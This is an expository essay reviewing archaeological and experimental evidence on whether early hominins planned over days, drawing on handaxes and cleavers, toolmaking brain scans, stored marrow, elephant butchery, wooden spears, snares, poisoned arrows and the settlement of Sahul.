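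Completing many steps in one session doesn't prove that someone could spread them over a week. While working, a toolmaker can see from the half-finished core what to do next. Someone who leaves it overnight has to remember the purpose or recognise it again in the morning, and may by then be hungry, cold or busy with something else. Acheulean toolmakers may well have been capable of this, and they could have made a cleaver to use three days later, but a finished cleaver looks the same whether its maker used it then or within the hour.

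The tools do provide some evidence that their makers kept pursuing a goal over shorter periods. A toolmaker who keeps trimming a flake to reduce its bulk, while taking care not to spoil the edge, is pursuing one goal through several smaller ones. Herzlinger and colleagues argue that this required more working memory (the ability to keep information in mind while using it) than Oldowan toolmaking did. This inference seems reasonable for the hour or so that the work lasted.

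### Three sets of handaxes at Melka Kunture

Méndez-Quintas, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Random walks in handaxe knapping before 1.2 million years ago*, found that handaxes at Melka Kunture in the Ethiopian highlands did not become steadily more regular over time, as we might expect if Acheulean planning gradually improved. They compared 64 handaxes from three layers at two sites 3.5 km apart, all more than 1.2 million years old. At Simbiro, level C lies beneath level B and is therefore older.

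| | Atebella II | Simbiro, level B | Simbiro, level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handaxes | 18 | 33 | 13 |
| Main stone | Coarse volcanic rock | Coarse volcanic rock | Obsidian |
| Average number of flake scars | 43 | 16 | 39 |
| Share with extra trimming along the edge | 84% | 27% | 85% |

At Simbiro, people worked the older handaxes much more thoroughly than the later ones. This may be partly because the older ones are all obsidian, which is easier to flake finely. But the handaxes at Atebella II have even more scars, and nearly all of them are made of coarse rock, so the stone can't explain the whole difference. Most of the Atebella II handaxes also show signs of soft-hammer flaking, a technique that archaeologists usually report from sites less than 1 million years old. Méndez-Quintas and colleagues conclude that toolmakers responded flexibly to the available stone and to immediate needs.

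However, evidence from three early layers cannot rule out improvement over the following million years. Méndez-Quintas and colleagues contrast their findings with studies covering longer periods, including one that reports a marked rise in handaxe-making skill in Britain about half a million years ago. Toolmaking also seems to have changed earlier at Melka Wakena, another site in the Ethiopian highlands. Gossa and Hovers (2022), in *Continuity and change in lithic techno-economy of the early Acheulian*, found only a few crude handaxes and similar tools there from about 1.6 Ma. By about 1.4 Ma, toolmakers preferred a glassy volcanic rock and put more work into their large tools.

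Skill could therefore have risen over long periods while varying widely from place to place. Neither pattern is much evidence for or against planning over days, because someone could plan a job a week ahead and need only a rough handaxe for it, and an expert may be able to make a beautiful one in half an hour.

The cleavers at Melka Kunture are more useful for dating long sequences of steps. Level B at Simbiro also contained 70 cleavers, and people made many of them on flakes from cores they had prepared in advance. They made the handaxes on large flakes without such a fixed pattern. Herzlinger and colleagues found a similar difference at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, but the Simbiro tools are at least 400,000 years older.

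### Was the form of handaxes partly inherited?

A more basic doubt is whether making a handaxe required a plan at all. Corbey, Jagich and colleagues (2016), in *The Acheulean Handaxe*, argue that its form may have been partly under genetic control. They suggest that genes may have influenced the choice of stone, the method and the basic design, while toolmakers refined the details by learning from others.

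Corbey and colleagues' main argument is that handaxes changed too little to be explained by copying alone. People copying an object in experiments typically get its size wrong by 3 to 5%, and these errors build up when others copy the copies. If each copy is randomly about 3% too large or too small and nobody corrects the mistakes, the typical deviation grows with the square root of the number of copies. After 1,000 copies, a typical deviation would leave a 14 cm handaxe roughly 5 cm or 36 cm long. Corbey and colleagues estimate that people made handaxes for about 100,000 generations, yet one study found less variation in size than copying errors should have produced.

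The argument's weak point is its assumption that nobody corrected the mistakes. A person who made a 36 cm handaxe would soon notice that it was awkward to hold. Hosfield and colleagues point out that modern women preferred handaxes about 65 mm wide and modern men preferred them about 93 mm wide, and that 88% of a sample of 3,556 Acheulean handaxes were between 50 and 110 mm wide. They add that the method also limits the shape, because thinning a stone from all sides to get an edge around it usually produces an oval or heart shape.

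Corbey and colleagues also cite handaxes from southern China, found about 1,500 km beyond where archaeologists had expected them. They consider it unlikely that people kept passing down the knowledge of how to make handaxes through generations that had no suitable stone. They suggest that genes for making handaxes could instead have remained inactive until such stone became available. But natural selection can't preserve a gene for a behaviour that nobody performs, unless the gene is useful for something else. People might also have brought the technique with them or invented it again, although Corbey and colleagues consider independent invention a less simple explanation.

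Local habits are the best evidence for social learning. Many handaxes at Boxgrove have a *tranchet* finish, in which a final blow across the tip removes a flake and leaves a sharp edge. This finish was unusually common there, even though Hosfield and colleagues know of no major difference in how people butchered animals. A habit shared by a few generations in one place is easier to explain by learning than by genes. McNabb later argued that a social origin is also the simpler explanation for handaxes in general. *The Island Test for Cumulative Culture in the Paleolithic* (Tennie, Braun and colleagues, 2016) questions the assumption that early toolmakers needed to copy each other faithfully. If they didn't, some of the similarity between their tools may have come from individuals finding the same solution for themselves.

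The question of planning depends less on whether toolmakers inherited or learned the form of a handaxe than on whether they had an overall goal while making it. Corbey and colleagues compare handaxes to the nests of long-tailed tits, which build a hollow ball from thousands of pieces of lichen, moss and spider's web. The bird responds to the current state of the nest with a small set of inherited movements, and may not picture the finished nest. The first pieces are useless without the later ones, just as a prepared core is useless until the flake comes off, so a sequence of dependent steps doesn't by itself prove that the maker had a plan.

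The cleaver makers' flexibility is stronger evidence of planning. They could make a similar cutting edge in at least two ways, and they did no further work on a flake that was already good enough. Birds also adjust to their materials, so the difference is one of degree, but a small set of inherited responses seems unlikely to explain both the Kombewa method and the careful preparation of an ordinary core. The toolmakers probably had a cleaver in mind while they worked, at least from when they prepared the flake.

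## What experiments with modern toolmakers can and cannot show

A cleaver's form suggests that its maker had the finished tool in mind. We can't watch that person at work, but researchers can teach living people to make similar tools. Volunteers learn Oldowan flaking, handaxe making or both, while researchers measure their tools, their mistakes and often their brains. If making handaxes requires more planning than making simple flakes, people should approach the two tasks differently.

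### Judging the next blow

Stout, Hecht and colleagues trained six archaeology students at Exeter University in toolmaking for an average of 167 hours over 22 months (*Cognitive Demands of Lower Paleolithic Toolmaking*, 2015). At the start, middle and end of the training, they scanned the students' brains with fMRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity.

The students couldn't knap stone inside a scanner, so they watched short videos of half-finished cores. A red dot marked where the next blow would land, and a white area showed the flake it would supposedly remove. Sometimes the students judged whether the blow would produce that flake. At other times they judged strategy, meaning whether this was a good place to strike given the tool the maker wanted. They saw the same videos for both questions, so differences in what they saw can't explain differences in how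 their brains responded to the two questions.

With training, the students got better at judging strategy but not at predicting flakes. The table compares their judgements with the tools they made outside the scanner. A correlation of 1 would mean that the students' results fell in the same order whether ranked by judgement or by toolmaking, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated.

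| | Oldowan flaking | Handaxe making |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Total area of the flakes | Width divided by thickness |
| Average at first and last test | 6,253 and 19,008 mm² | 2.23 and 2.25 |
| Correlation with all judgements | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Correlation with strategy judgements | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Correlation with flake predictions | −0.15 | 0.58 |

Only the correlations for handaxes were statistically significant, the last of them just barely. Stout and colleagues conclude that handaxe makers normally predict and evaluate the result of a blow, while people can make Oldowan flakes well without doing so. This makes sense because an Oldowan toolmaker who gets an unexpected flake can strike another, whereas someone thinning a handaxe needs particular flakes in a particular order.

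But the evidence for this contrast is weak. The correlations combine repeated measurements of the same six students, and with so few measurements, the difference between 0.75 and 0.44 could easily be due to chance. The handaxes also didn't get thinner on average. The students who judged better made thinner handaxes, but this doesn't show that learning to judge improved anyone's handaxes. Small samples are common because training takes a long time. The experiment in *Skill and efficiency in Acheulian giant core reduction* had five toolmakers, only one of them an expert.

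The scans pointed to part of the dorsal prefrontal cortex, an area in the upper front of the brain that helps people keep track of information and work with it. By the last scan, it was more active when students judged strategy for handaxes than when they predicted the flakes. More activity there was also associated with more correct answers about strategy, although it accounted for only about 9% of the variation. But at the first scan, the area responded more to strategy questions about Oldowan cores than to those about handaxes, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that beginners were trying out different approaches. They didn't correct this result for the many places in the brain they tested, which makes a false positive more likely.

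While judging strategy, the students showed stronger links between this area and other frontal areas, including one that helps people remember what they intend to do. But each judgement took only seconds, and the question reminded the students what the goal was, so this is not good evidence of long-term goals.

### Learning with and without words

Putt, Wijeakumar and colleagues (2017), in *The Functional Brain Networks that Underlie Early Stone Age Tool Manufacture*, measured people's brain activity while they struck stone. Participants wore a cap that shines near-infrared light into the head to detect changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface. Movement disturbs this method less than it disturbs fMRI.

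The 31 beginners had seven one-hour lessons, in which they watched videos of an expert and practised. Fifteen heard his explanations, while the other 16 watched without sound. After the last lesson, they made Oldowan flakes in five one-minute periods and worked on Acheulean tools in fifteen others, with short rests in between.

The Acheulean task produced more activity in an area involved in visual working memory and another that helps plan sequences of movements. Areas that process sound were also more active, perhaps because the participants listened to each blow to judge whether an edge was ready for the next flake. Putt and colleagues found little activity in this network during the Oldowan task, where each blow is largely independent of the others. They compare the network to the one that trained pianists use when they play.

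The right-hand counterpart of Broca's area, a region important for speech, was active during the Acheulean task only in the group that had heard the explanations. Other researchers had taken similar overlaps in brain activity between toolmaking and language as evidence that the two evolved together. For example, Uomini and Meyer (2013), in *Shared Brain Lateralization Patterns in Language and Acheulean Stone Tool Production*, measured blood flow to the two halves of the brain in ten experienced toolmakers. The balance between the halves changed similarly when a person began working on a handaxe and when they silently thought of words beginning with a given letter. But people who learned a craft through words may talk themselves through it, and interviews after Putt and colleagues' experiment suggest that some participants did.

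Putt, Wijeakumar and Spencer later compared brain scans from the same experiment, taken after the first, fourth and seventh lessons (*Prefrontal cortex activation supports the emergence of Early Stone Age toolmaking skill*, 2019). The left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is important for working memory, was more active in the Acheulean task than in the Oldowan one. Oldowan flaking became largely automatic in less than four hours of training, but the Acheulean task did not become automatic during the experiment.

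These results support the idea that making a handaxe requires people to keep more in mind than striking simple flakes does. They provide little evidence about planning overnight, since the participants worked for a minute at a time with the stone in front of them. Uomini and Meyer's toolmakers worked for about 30 seconds at a time, for nine minutes in total.

### Does brain activity show what a hominin needed?

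A brain scan shows what happens in a living person's brain during a task, but not whether the task could be done in another way. Similarly, many people today would use a phone to work out 17 times 24, but that doesn't mean their great-grandparents couldn't multiply without one.

In Putt and colleagues' experiment, people who had heard explanations used the counterpart of Broca's area, but those who had watched in silence made tools about equally well without it. If everyone had heard the explanations, the researchers might have concluded that handaxe making depends on that area. Handaxe making may not require the activity linked to working memory either. *Homo erectus* had a smaller brain and may have relied more on slow repetition or on different brain areas.

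Putt and colleagues admit that inferring hominins' mental abilities from modern toolmakers is "an inexact science", but argue that hominins who made the same tools in the same order probably had at least the minimum abilities that modern people need to make them. This is convincing when working the stone requires a particular ability. For example, anyone who has to prepare an edge before striking a thinning flake needs some way of keeping those two steps in order. But a brain scan can't separate the minimum needed for the task from everything else a modern brain does at the same time.

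In the 2019 analysis, the researchers also consider whether modern people might use advanced working memory for any new problem. They argue that the prefrontal area would then have been about as active during Oldowan flaking. It was not, which makes it less likely that the area responds equally to all unfamiliar stonework. But modern people could still use it for difficult tasks that earlier hominins managed in another way.

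The tasks also differed in more than difficulty. At the first scan, participants had already had an hour's lesson in simple flaking but none in Acheulean techniques, so some of the extra activity may reflect how new the Acheulean task was to them. They also always did the Oldowan task first, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have affected the results.

Stout and colleagues are more cautious about their own scans. They think such experiments can compare how much mental control different kinds of toolmaking demand, but can't show whether new tools led to changes in the brain or the other way round.

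Practising toolmaking may change the brain, so even two people with the same genes may have different brains when they make a stone tool. In *Neuroplasticity enables bio-cultural feedback in Paleolithic stone-tool making*, Hecht, Pargeter and colleagues (2023) scanned the brain's nerve connections in 17 people who practised handaxe making for about 80 hours and 16 who didn't practise. Their standard measure showed no overall change in the trained group. A more sensitive analysis found a change, compared with the untrained group, in a pathway linking the right frontal and parietal areas. The change became significant only by the last scan, by which time four trained and three untrained people had dropped out.

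People with more than ten years' experience of crafts such as carpentry and sculpture made better handaxes at their first attempt, and this pathway changed more in them during training. Hecht and colleagues suggest that learning one craft can make the next easier to learn, although people with a talent for such work may also be more likely to take it up. Either way, ancient toolmakers had spent their lives doing different things from modern volunteers, and some of those things may have prepared them better for working stone.

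### What predicted a learner's skill

In *Understanding stone tool-making skill acquisition*, Pargeter, Khreisheh and Stout (2019) examined the handaxes from this training programme. The 17 learners had an instructor at every session and made a test handaxe before training began and after roughly every ten hours of training. The researchers scored these handaxes using measurements such as symmetry and how much of the edge had flakes removed from both faces. Scores rose quickly for about 30 hours, then levelled off, and seemed to be rising again when the training ended.

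Before the training, the learners had also taken two psychological tests. In the Tower of London test, a person moves beads between pegs to match a pattern in as few moves as possible. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, they sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Learners who did better on either test tended to make better handaxes during the early period of rapid learning, but the correlations were only about 0.35 and soon faded. Later, learners who had practised for more hours per day of the programme tended to make better handaxes (a correlation of 0.4).

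Neither test measures whether someone can keep a goal for days. The Tower of London measures planning over a few moves. The card test even penalises people for persisting with an outdated rule.

Pargeter and colleagues argue that learners need motivation, persistence and self-control to keep practising through long periods with little improvement. They cite a study of the US National Spelling Bee in which competitors with more "grit", or long-term perseverance, ranked higher because they had practised more. The study makes their argument plausible, but they didn't measure self-control or grit in their own learners.

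The amount of practice per day is a poor measure of determination. The researchers tried to give everyone the same schedule, and the differences came from the learners' other commitments and events in their lives. Someone with a quiet month at work could practise more without being any more determined. The researchers had also selected people through written statements and interviews, partly to find motivated volunteers, so there may have been few easily discouraged learners for comparison. Even so, six of the 17 left before the final test.

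The traits that help a learner can also depend on the teaching. In *Testing the effect of learning conditions and individual motor/cognitive differences*, Pargeter, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave 23 people two hours to learn Oldowan flaking. Some only watched a toolmaker, while others received active teaching. Two hours was too short to show improvement, but teaching greatly changed how strength, visual working memory and a tendency to learn from others affected the results. We can't tell from modern learners which traits would have helped hominins most unless we know how hominins taught each other.

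### Is months of practice a sign of goal persistence?

Pargeter and colleagues extrapolated each learner's progress beyond the end of the training and estimated that the learners would need between 121 and 441 hours to reach the top score, with a median of 225. At an hour a day, 225 hours is about seven and a half months. The estimate is rough because progress didn't follow a smooth curve. But after up to 90 hours of training, the learners' handaxes were still less refined than those from Boxgrove.

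Toolmakers at Boxgrove may have learned faster than the modern learners, because they probably started as children and regularly saw others make tools. But the modern learners had an expert instructor and a supply of suitable flint. Stout and colleagues also aimed to make their students as skilled as possible, not to simulate ancient learning, according to the project's website, *Learning to Be Human*. Unless hominins learned several times faster than these people, the best toolmakers at Boxgrove must have practised on many different days. Making a handaxe in 15 minutes could therefore depend on months of earlier practice.

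Practice meets one requirement for evidence of multi-day planning, because it took longer than a day. It's much less clear that the early sessions made sense only as preparation for later skill. A young hominin who wanted to make fine handaxes the following year, and kept practising despite many failures, would be pursuing a goal for far longer than any ape experiment has tested. But another could practise for just as many hours without such a goal, as children learn to walk over many months without planning to become good at it. Knocking flakes off a stone may be fun, and even a failed handaxe leaves sharp flakes that someone can use the same day.

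Other people can also keep a learner practising. Stout (2005) emphasises that social context is central to how stone adze makers at Langda, in Papua, learn their craft. A boy whose uncle works stone every morning may only need to join him. The volunteers in the training experiments similarly had appointments, an instructor and a supply of stone, so they didn't have to organise months of practice themselves.

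A fine handaxe can show that its maker had practised, but not why. The pieces that beginners spoiled may be more informative. Pargeter and colleagues point out that archaeologists probably wouldn't classify many of their learners' attempts as handaxes, and recommend studying whole collections, not just the recognisable tools. Training these learners used more than 1,000 kg of flint. If archaeologists found that beginners had repeatedly used up good stone that was hard to get, and left the sharp flakes unused, they would have some reason to think that people were giving up useful stone to build skill for the future. However, children playing with stone that adults had brought home could leave much the same waste.

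## Tasks that must have taken days: stored food, large carcasses, weapons and sea crossings

Some tasks, unlike making a handaxe, take longer than a day however skilled people are. Meat has to dry, for example, and a wide strait can take more than a day and a night to paddle across. Researchers can estimate a minimum time for such tasks by repeating the work themselves or by using figures from recent hunters.

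A task can take several days without any planning. For example, someone could eat part of a deer, sleep, and eat more of it the next morning. The most useful finds are therefore those where people did something that would benefit them only the next day or later.

### Marrow bones at Qesem Cave

Hominins used Qesem Cave, 12 km from Israel's Mediterranean coast, between about 420 and 200 ka. Nobody has firmly identified their species. According to *Using Bones to Shape Stones*, they hunted mostly fallow deer, began butchering them elsewhere and brought only some parts to the cave. In *Bone marrow storage and delayed consumption at Middle Pleistocene Qesem Cave, Israel*, Blasco López, Rosell and colleagues (2019) argue that the hominins kept metapodials, the long bones of a deer's lower legs, for weeks before eating the marrow.

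The researchers had noticed heavy chopping marks on these bones. This part of the leg has no meat and very little fat, so a butcher would have little reason to work so hard there. They suspected that the skin had dried onto the bone before anyone removed it. To test this, they left 79 red deer metapodials to dry for up to nine weeks, some outdoors in autumn, some outdoors in spring and some in a chamber that imitated Israel's climate. Each week they skinned some of the outdoor bones with tools like those available at Qesem, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Prehistoric Deer Bones May Offer the Earliest Evidence of Ancient Food Storage*. Science Focus' *Ancient humans stored bone marrow in earliest example of preserved food* reports that skinning after two weeks or more of drying left mainly short incisions and sawing marks, which were more numerous from the fourth week. The marks on the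 driest bones looked much like those from the cave.

In autumn, the marrow kept its nutrients until the ninth week, but in spring and in the chamber it had lost much of its nutritional value by the third. The chamber was meant to match conditions in Israel, so marrow there probably stayed nutritious for less than nine weeks during much of the year. However, hunting at Qesem peaked from late summer through autumn, when the marrow may have kept longer.

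If the comparison of the marks is right, people ate marrow at least two weeks after the kill, a far longer delay than in any of the ape experiments. But they may not have saved it on purpose, since people would naturally eat the meat first, toss the lower legs aside and crack them open later, when hunting was poor. The chimpanzee that came back for its half-eaten tortoise may have done the same over a single night. In Tel Aviv University's *Study finds prehistoric humans ate bone marrow like canned soup*, the researchers say that people left the skin on to preserve the marrow for times of need. But leaving the skin on also saves work, so it doesn't show that people meant to preserve the marrow. Ruth Blasco refers more cautiously to "possible later consumption" in *A pantry from 400,000 years ago*, a statement from CENIEH, the Spanish research centre where she works.

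Ash may be better evidence of storage than the bones. Lemorini, Cristiani and colleagues (2020), in *The use of ash at Late Lower Paleolithic Qesem Cave, Israel*, compared wear and residues on flint tools from the cave with those on replicas. They conclude that people used ash to preserve food for later meals and hides for later processing. Covering food with ash has no benefit if the food is eaten straight away, so ash-covered food would be hard to explain as scraps left in a corner. But people often lit fires at Qesem, and the upper half of the deposits contains a lot of ash, so food or hides lying on the floor could have picked it up by accident.

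### Butchering a ten-tonne elephant

About 125,000 years ago, Neanderthals butchered straight-tusked elephants beside the lakes at Neumark-Nord in eastern Germany. Males of this species weighed up to 13 tonnes, roughly twice as much as African elephants. Gaudzinski-Windheuser, Kindler and colleagues examined 3,122 bones and teeth from at least 57 animals and found cut marks in nearly every group of bones they studied (*Hunting and processing of straight-tusked elephants 125.000 years ago*, 2023).

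Neanderthals probably hunted the elephants, as Gaudzinski-Windheuser and colleagues conclude. Of 35 whose age earlier researchers could determine, 94% were over 25 years old, and an unusually large number were male. Natural deaths would have included many more young animals. The team suggests that Neanderthals preferred adult males because these usually live alone, without a herd to protect them.

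The researchers based their estimate of how long the butchery took on figures for African elephants. Butchering one takes 100 to 300 person-hours, or 745 including drying and smoking the meat. They assumed that butchering a ten-tonne male took at least twice as long. As a very rough estimate, they suggest that 25 people could have butchered the animal and preserved the meat in three to five days. The table converts the figures into days, assuming a ten-hour working day.

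| Work | Person-hours | Days for 25 people | Days for 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butchering an African elephant | 100–300 | 0.4–1.2 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Butchering a ten-tonne elephant | 200–600 | 0.8–2.4 | 0.2–0.6 |
| Butchering an African elephant, drying and smoking the meat | 745 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| The same for a ten-tonne elephant, if everything takes twice as long | 1,490 | 6.0 | 1.5 |

Three to five days for 25 people is 750 to 1,250 person-hours, so the estimate is slightly low if preserving twice as much meat takes twice as long. It may also be low because a group of 25 normally includes children. But if the Neanderthals did not preserve the meat, 25 adults could have finished in a day or two, and 100 could have finished within a single day. The estimate of several days therefore depends mainly on whether they preserved it. If they did, extra helpers could have sped up the cutting but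 not the drying.

The argument that people preserved food at Neumark-Nord is based on the amount of food available, because nobody has found direct traces of drying or smoking there. Gaudzinski-Windheuser and colleagues calculate that a ten-tonne elephant provided at least 2,500 daily rations of 4,000 kilocalories. That would feed 25 people for 100 days or 100 people for 25 days, and it would take more than 350 people to finish it within a week.

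A long stay beside a carcass would have needed no plan, because Neanderthals could have cut off what they wanted each day until the meat went bad. But this doesn't explain the way they butchered the animals. They cut scraps of meat from the largest leg bones, which people who want only part of an elephant don't bother to do. The marks also suggest that they worked quickly on fresh carcasses, because the meat of a carcass left to ripen comes away in large pieces and the knife leaves few marks on the long bones. A small group with more than four tonnes of meat had no reason to strip the bones so quickly just to eat that day.

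Several hundred Neanderthals could have eaten an elephant without storing any of it, and recent hunter-gatherers sometimes gathered from a wide area when someone killed a large animal. Gaudzinski-Windheuser, Kindler and Roebroeks (2023), in *Widespread evidence for elephant exploitation by Last Interglacial Neanderthals*, found similar butchery at two other sites of the same age and left open whether Neanderthals stored the meat or gathered in large groups to eat it. Storage seems more likely, because gatherings of several hundred would be far larger than archaeologists usually assume for Neanderthals. Even an exceptionally large group of 100 would have had weeks of food left after the first feast.

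Habit is also a weaker explanation here than for stone tools. The remains from the main layer suggest about one elephant every five or six years over some 300 years, not counting those that mining destroyed. A Neanderthal might have helped butcher only a few elephants in a lifetime, at least at this lake. But Neanderthals also killed horses, cattle and deer there, and anyone who had learned to preserve horse meat could have preserved elephant meat the same way.

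Preparing for the hunt could have taken longer than the butchery. Gaudzinski-Windheuser and colleagues mention that recent hunters dug pits for large animals or drove them into mud. Digging a pit would be excellent evidence of planning, since a pit provides no food until an animal falls in. However, the suggestion that hunters at Neumark-Nord used these methods rests only on the comparison with recent hunters.

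### Bones saved for their fat

On the edge of a pond at Neumark-Nord, Neanderthals smashed the bones of at least 172 large mammals, mostly horses, wild cattle and deer. *Large-scale processing of within-bone nutrients by Neanderthals, 125,000 years ago* (Kindler, Gaudzinski-Windheuser and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Neanderthals wanted the fat. People can safely process only about 300 g of protein a day, which provides about 1,200 kilocalories, so anyone living mainly on meat needs another source of energy. Recent hunter-gatherers got fat out of spongy bone by breaking it into small pieces, boiling them for several hours and skimming off the fat when the water cooled.

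The excavators recovered 118,774 pieces of bone and teeth, and about two-thirds of those they measured were shorter than 3 cm. People had broken most of the long bones when the bone was still fresh, and had mainly brought the parts richest in fat. Hammerstones, anvils, charcoal and heated bones lay among the fragments. Kindler and colleagues have no direct evidence that anyone boiled the bones, but they note that experimenters have heated water in deerskin or birch-bark containers placed directly on a fire.

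Breaking and boiling a batch of bones would take no more than a day, but people may have saved up the bones beforehand. The animals died in every season, yet most of their remains lay within about 50 m², with almost no gnawing by carnivores and a thick cover of sediment that had built up fast. Kindler and colleagues suggest that hunters stored surplus parts of carcasses around the lakes, perhaps under water, and later brought them to the pond in one or a few large deliveries. People would have had a reason to save bones, because extracting the fat is so laborious that it is worthwhile only with a large quantity.

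If this is right, some Neanderthals set food aside for weeks or months. But Kindler and colleagues call the idea speculation, and there is a simpler explanation. The pond had water, fuel and stone close by, so people could have brought fat-rich bones there after each successful hunt. The sediment shows only that the bones accumulated within a period of somewhere between 288 and 455 years. Kindler and colleagues have good reasons to think it happened much faster, but even a dozen visits over two years would count as very fast in archaeology, and they would not require storage.

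### Joined logs and wooden spears

Most wood of this age has rotted, but waterlogged sand at Kalambo Falls in Zambia preserved two logs that somebody had fitted together. Barham, Duller and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for the earliest structural use of wood*, dated the surrounding sand by luminescence to at least 476,000 years ago, give or take 23,000. The makers left handaxes and cleavers in the same sand, but no fossils of them have been found there, so their species is uncertain.

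The upper log is 141 cm long and has a notch about 13 cm long and 11 cm wide. A larger trunk passes underneath through the notch. Both logs have tapered ends, and marks of chopping and scraping show that people shaped the notch. Barham and colleagues suggest that the logs belonged to a raised platform, a walkway or the foundation of a dwelling, which would have been useful on a floodplain. The archaeologist Desmond Clark had found a similar grooved log at Kalambo decades earlier and also thought it came from a structure.

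The joint is good evidence of dependent steps, because cutting the notch makes little sense without a second log to put in it. But it is weak evidence of planning over days, because a person with a good handaxe could plausibly cut such a notch in a few hours. A whole platform would take longer, but archaeologists have only this one joint, and the builders of a platform could have seen each morning from the half-built structure what to do next. Building it would count as preparing for a future need if people raised a floor before the river flooded, but not if they laid down logs because they were already standing in mud.

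The wooden spears from Schöningen in northern Germany have a clearer purpose. The site contained nine spears, a lance and six double-pointed sticks, together with about 1,500 flint artefacts and the remains of more than 50 butchered horses. Hunters had repeatedly ambushed horses on a lake shore. Archaeologists first dated the hunting to about 400,000 years ago and later settled on roughly 300,000. *Revised age for Schöningen hunting spears indicates intensification of Neanderthal cooperative behavior* (2025) lowers the age again, to about 200,000 years, based on the slow chemical change of amino acids in fossils from the same layer and a reassessment of the region's other dates.

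The new date matters because researchers have often used Schöningen to show what hominins before the Neanderthals could do. At 200,000 years old, the spears belong to Neanderthals of the Middle Palaeolithic, a period with evidence of communal hunting at several other sites too. Europeans may still have had spears much earlier, since *The wooden artifacts from Schöningen's Spear Horizon* dates the continent's early wooden spears to between 400,000 and 120,000 years ago. But the revision removes the evidence that people were using spears to hunt herds together that early.

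On either date, the spears are not evidence that anyone kept a goal overnight, because someone could carve a spear and use it within a day. Hunters may well have kept good spears for months, but they could have done so without planning a particular hunt. An ambush requires people to take up positions before the horses arrive and not move too soon. This takes a lot of self-control, but perhaps only for an hour.

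### Snares and glues

A hunter who throws a spear sees at once whether it hit, but snaring an animal takes longer. The hunter ties a loop across an animal's path and then has to leave, because staying nearby would frighten the animal off. If an animal does walk into the loop, the hunter gets it hours later, often the next day, and only by remembering where the snare is and going back to check.

This delay makes snares hard to invent through a series of short-term decisions. A hunter who sets a snare uses time and good cord but gets nothing right away. An animal that repeats whatever has just brought it food would have little reason to set another, particularly as most snares are empty on most mornings. A child could learn the routine by copying a parent, but somebody first had to connect setting the loop with finding an animal in it the next day.

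The archaeologist Lyn Wadley has argued that people in South Africa used snares or traps more than 60,000 years ago. Her main evidence comes from Sibudu, a rock shelter in KwaZulu-Natal, where some layers contain many bones of small forest animals such as the blue duiker, an antelope about the size of a hare. These animals are hard to spear in thick undergrowth and much easier to snare. But no snare survives from this period, and people can also catch small antelopes by driving them into nets, which requires cord and cooperation but catches the animal within minutes. The argument for snares therefore depends on how well nets and other methods can be ruled out.

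Wadley also experimented with the glues that people at Sibudu used to attach stone tips to handles. They mixed plant gum with ochre, a red iron-rich mineral, and sometimes added other ingredients. The gum varies from tree to tree, so the maker has to adjust the mixture while working, and must also dry it near a fire without overheating it. Wadley sees this as evidence of complex thinking, since the maker has to attend to several things at once. But like the cleavers at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, the glue is evidence of many dependent steps in a short time, since a person could mix it and finish the tool on the same day.

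### Slow poison

Poisoned arrows involve the same kind of delay as snares. Isaksson, Högberg and Lombard (2026), in *Direct evidence for poison use on microlithic arrowheads in Southern Africa*, analysed residues on ten small quartz tools from Umhlatuzana, another rock shelter in KwaZulu-Natal. The tools come from a layer about 60,000 years old. Earlier researchers had interpreted similar pieces from the site as arrow tips because of the damage on them.

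Isaksson and colleagues separated the compounds in each residue, broke them into fragments and used software to compare the pattern of fragment masses with those of known substances. They found buphanidrine, a toxic compound from plants of the amaryllis family, on five of the ten tools, and a related compound, epibuphanisine, on one of those five. On the software's scale, two of the five buphanidrine matches are good, one is fair and two are just below fair. But the researchers found the same two compounds on four arrowheads collected in South Africa in the eighteenth century, and in the juice of a living plant, *Boophone disticha*. Hunters in the region have long used the bulb of this plant for arrow poison.

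On one tool, the residue lies along the edge that was fixed to the shaft, so the poison was probably part of the glue. People may therefore have used the juice because it was sticky. It dries into a gum, and the Ju/'hoansi, a San people of the Kalahari, make an arrow glue from a related bulb. Isaksson and colleagues reply that the related bulb is not known to contain buphanidrine, and that people who knew their local plants well would have known that the bulb used on the tools was dangerous. People more likely used the juice as a poison, since the tools are arrow tips and the plant is a known arrow poison.

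San arrows from more recent times are too small to kill a large animal by the wound alone. The head stays under the skin while the poison spreads, and the animal usually runs for several kilometres. Hunters then track it, sometimes for a day or more according to Isaksson and colleagues, and often for days according to *Potential biomarkers for southern African hunter-gatherer arrow poisons*. A hunter who judged the method by its immediate effect would conclude that it had failed. Isaksson and colleagues argue that hunters must have understood that the poison would weaken the animal out of sight, and resisted the urge to do something else in the meantime.

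Following a wounded animal is better evidence of goal persistence than of planning, because the hunter can decide what to do next from each fresh footprint. The wait for the poison to work may also have been short. A small amount of this poison can kill a rodent within 20 to 30 minutes, and nobody knows how large the animals at Umhlatuzana were or whether the arrows worked the same way as later ones.

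The preparation is harder to explain without a plan. Someone had to dig up a bulb, collect the juice, thicken it in the sun or over a fire and put it on a tip, none of which provides food. Later hunters used more complex recipes. *Traditional Glue, Adhesive and Poison Used for Composite Weapons by Ju/'hoan San* describes one that combines beetle pupae with powdered seed pods and an extract of chewed bark, though there is no evidence of such mixtures at Umhlatuzana. *Boophone* poison on one set of arrows still contained active ingredients after 100 years, so hunters could have prepared it long before they needed it. But they could also have made it in the morning and gone hunting that afternoon.

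### Planned voyages to Australia and the Ryukyu Islands

During the last ice age the sea was lower, and Australia and New Guinea formed a single landmass called Sahul. People coming from Asia still had to make several sea crossings to reach it, at least one of them nearly 100 km long. No boats from these crossings have been found, so *Early human settlement of Sahul was not an accident* (2019) tests whether people needed to plan the journey. It combines maps of which coasts are visible from which others with simulations of ocean drift and of how a small founding population grows.

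In simulations, the chance of settling Sahul by accident stayed below 5% unless at least 40 adults were swept off an island at least once every 20 years. Recent hunter-gatherer groups average about 25 people, including children, so each of these accidents would have carried off more adults than an average group has members. The chance of arriving rose greatly when the simulated travellers chose when to leave and moved towards their destination at just half a knot. *Homo sapiens* had reached Sahul by at least 50,000 years ago, so the study concludes that people could plan voyages of several days by then.

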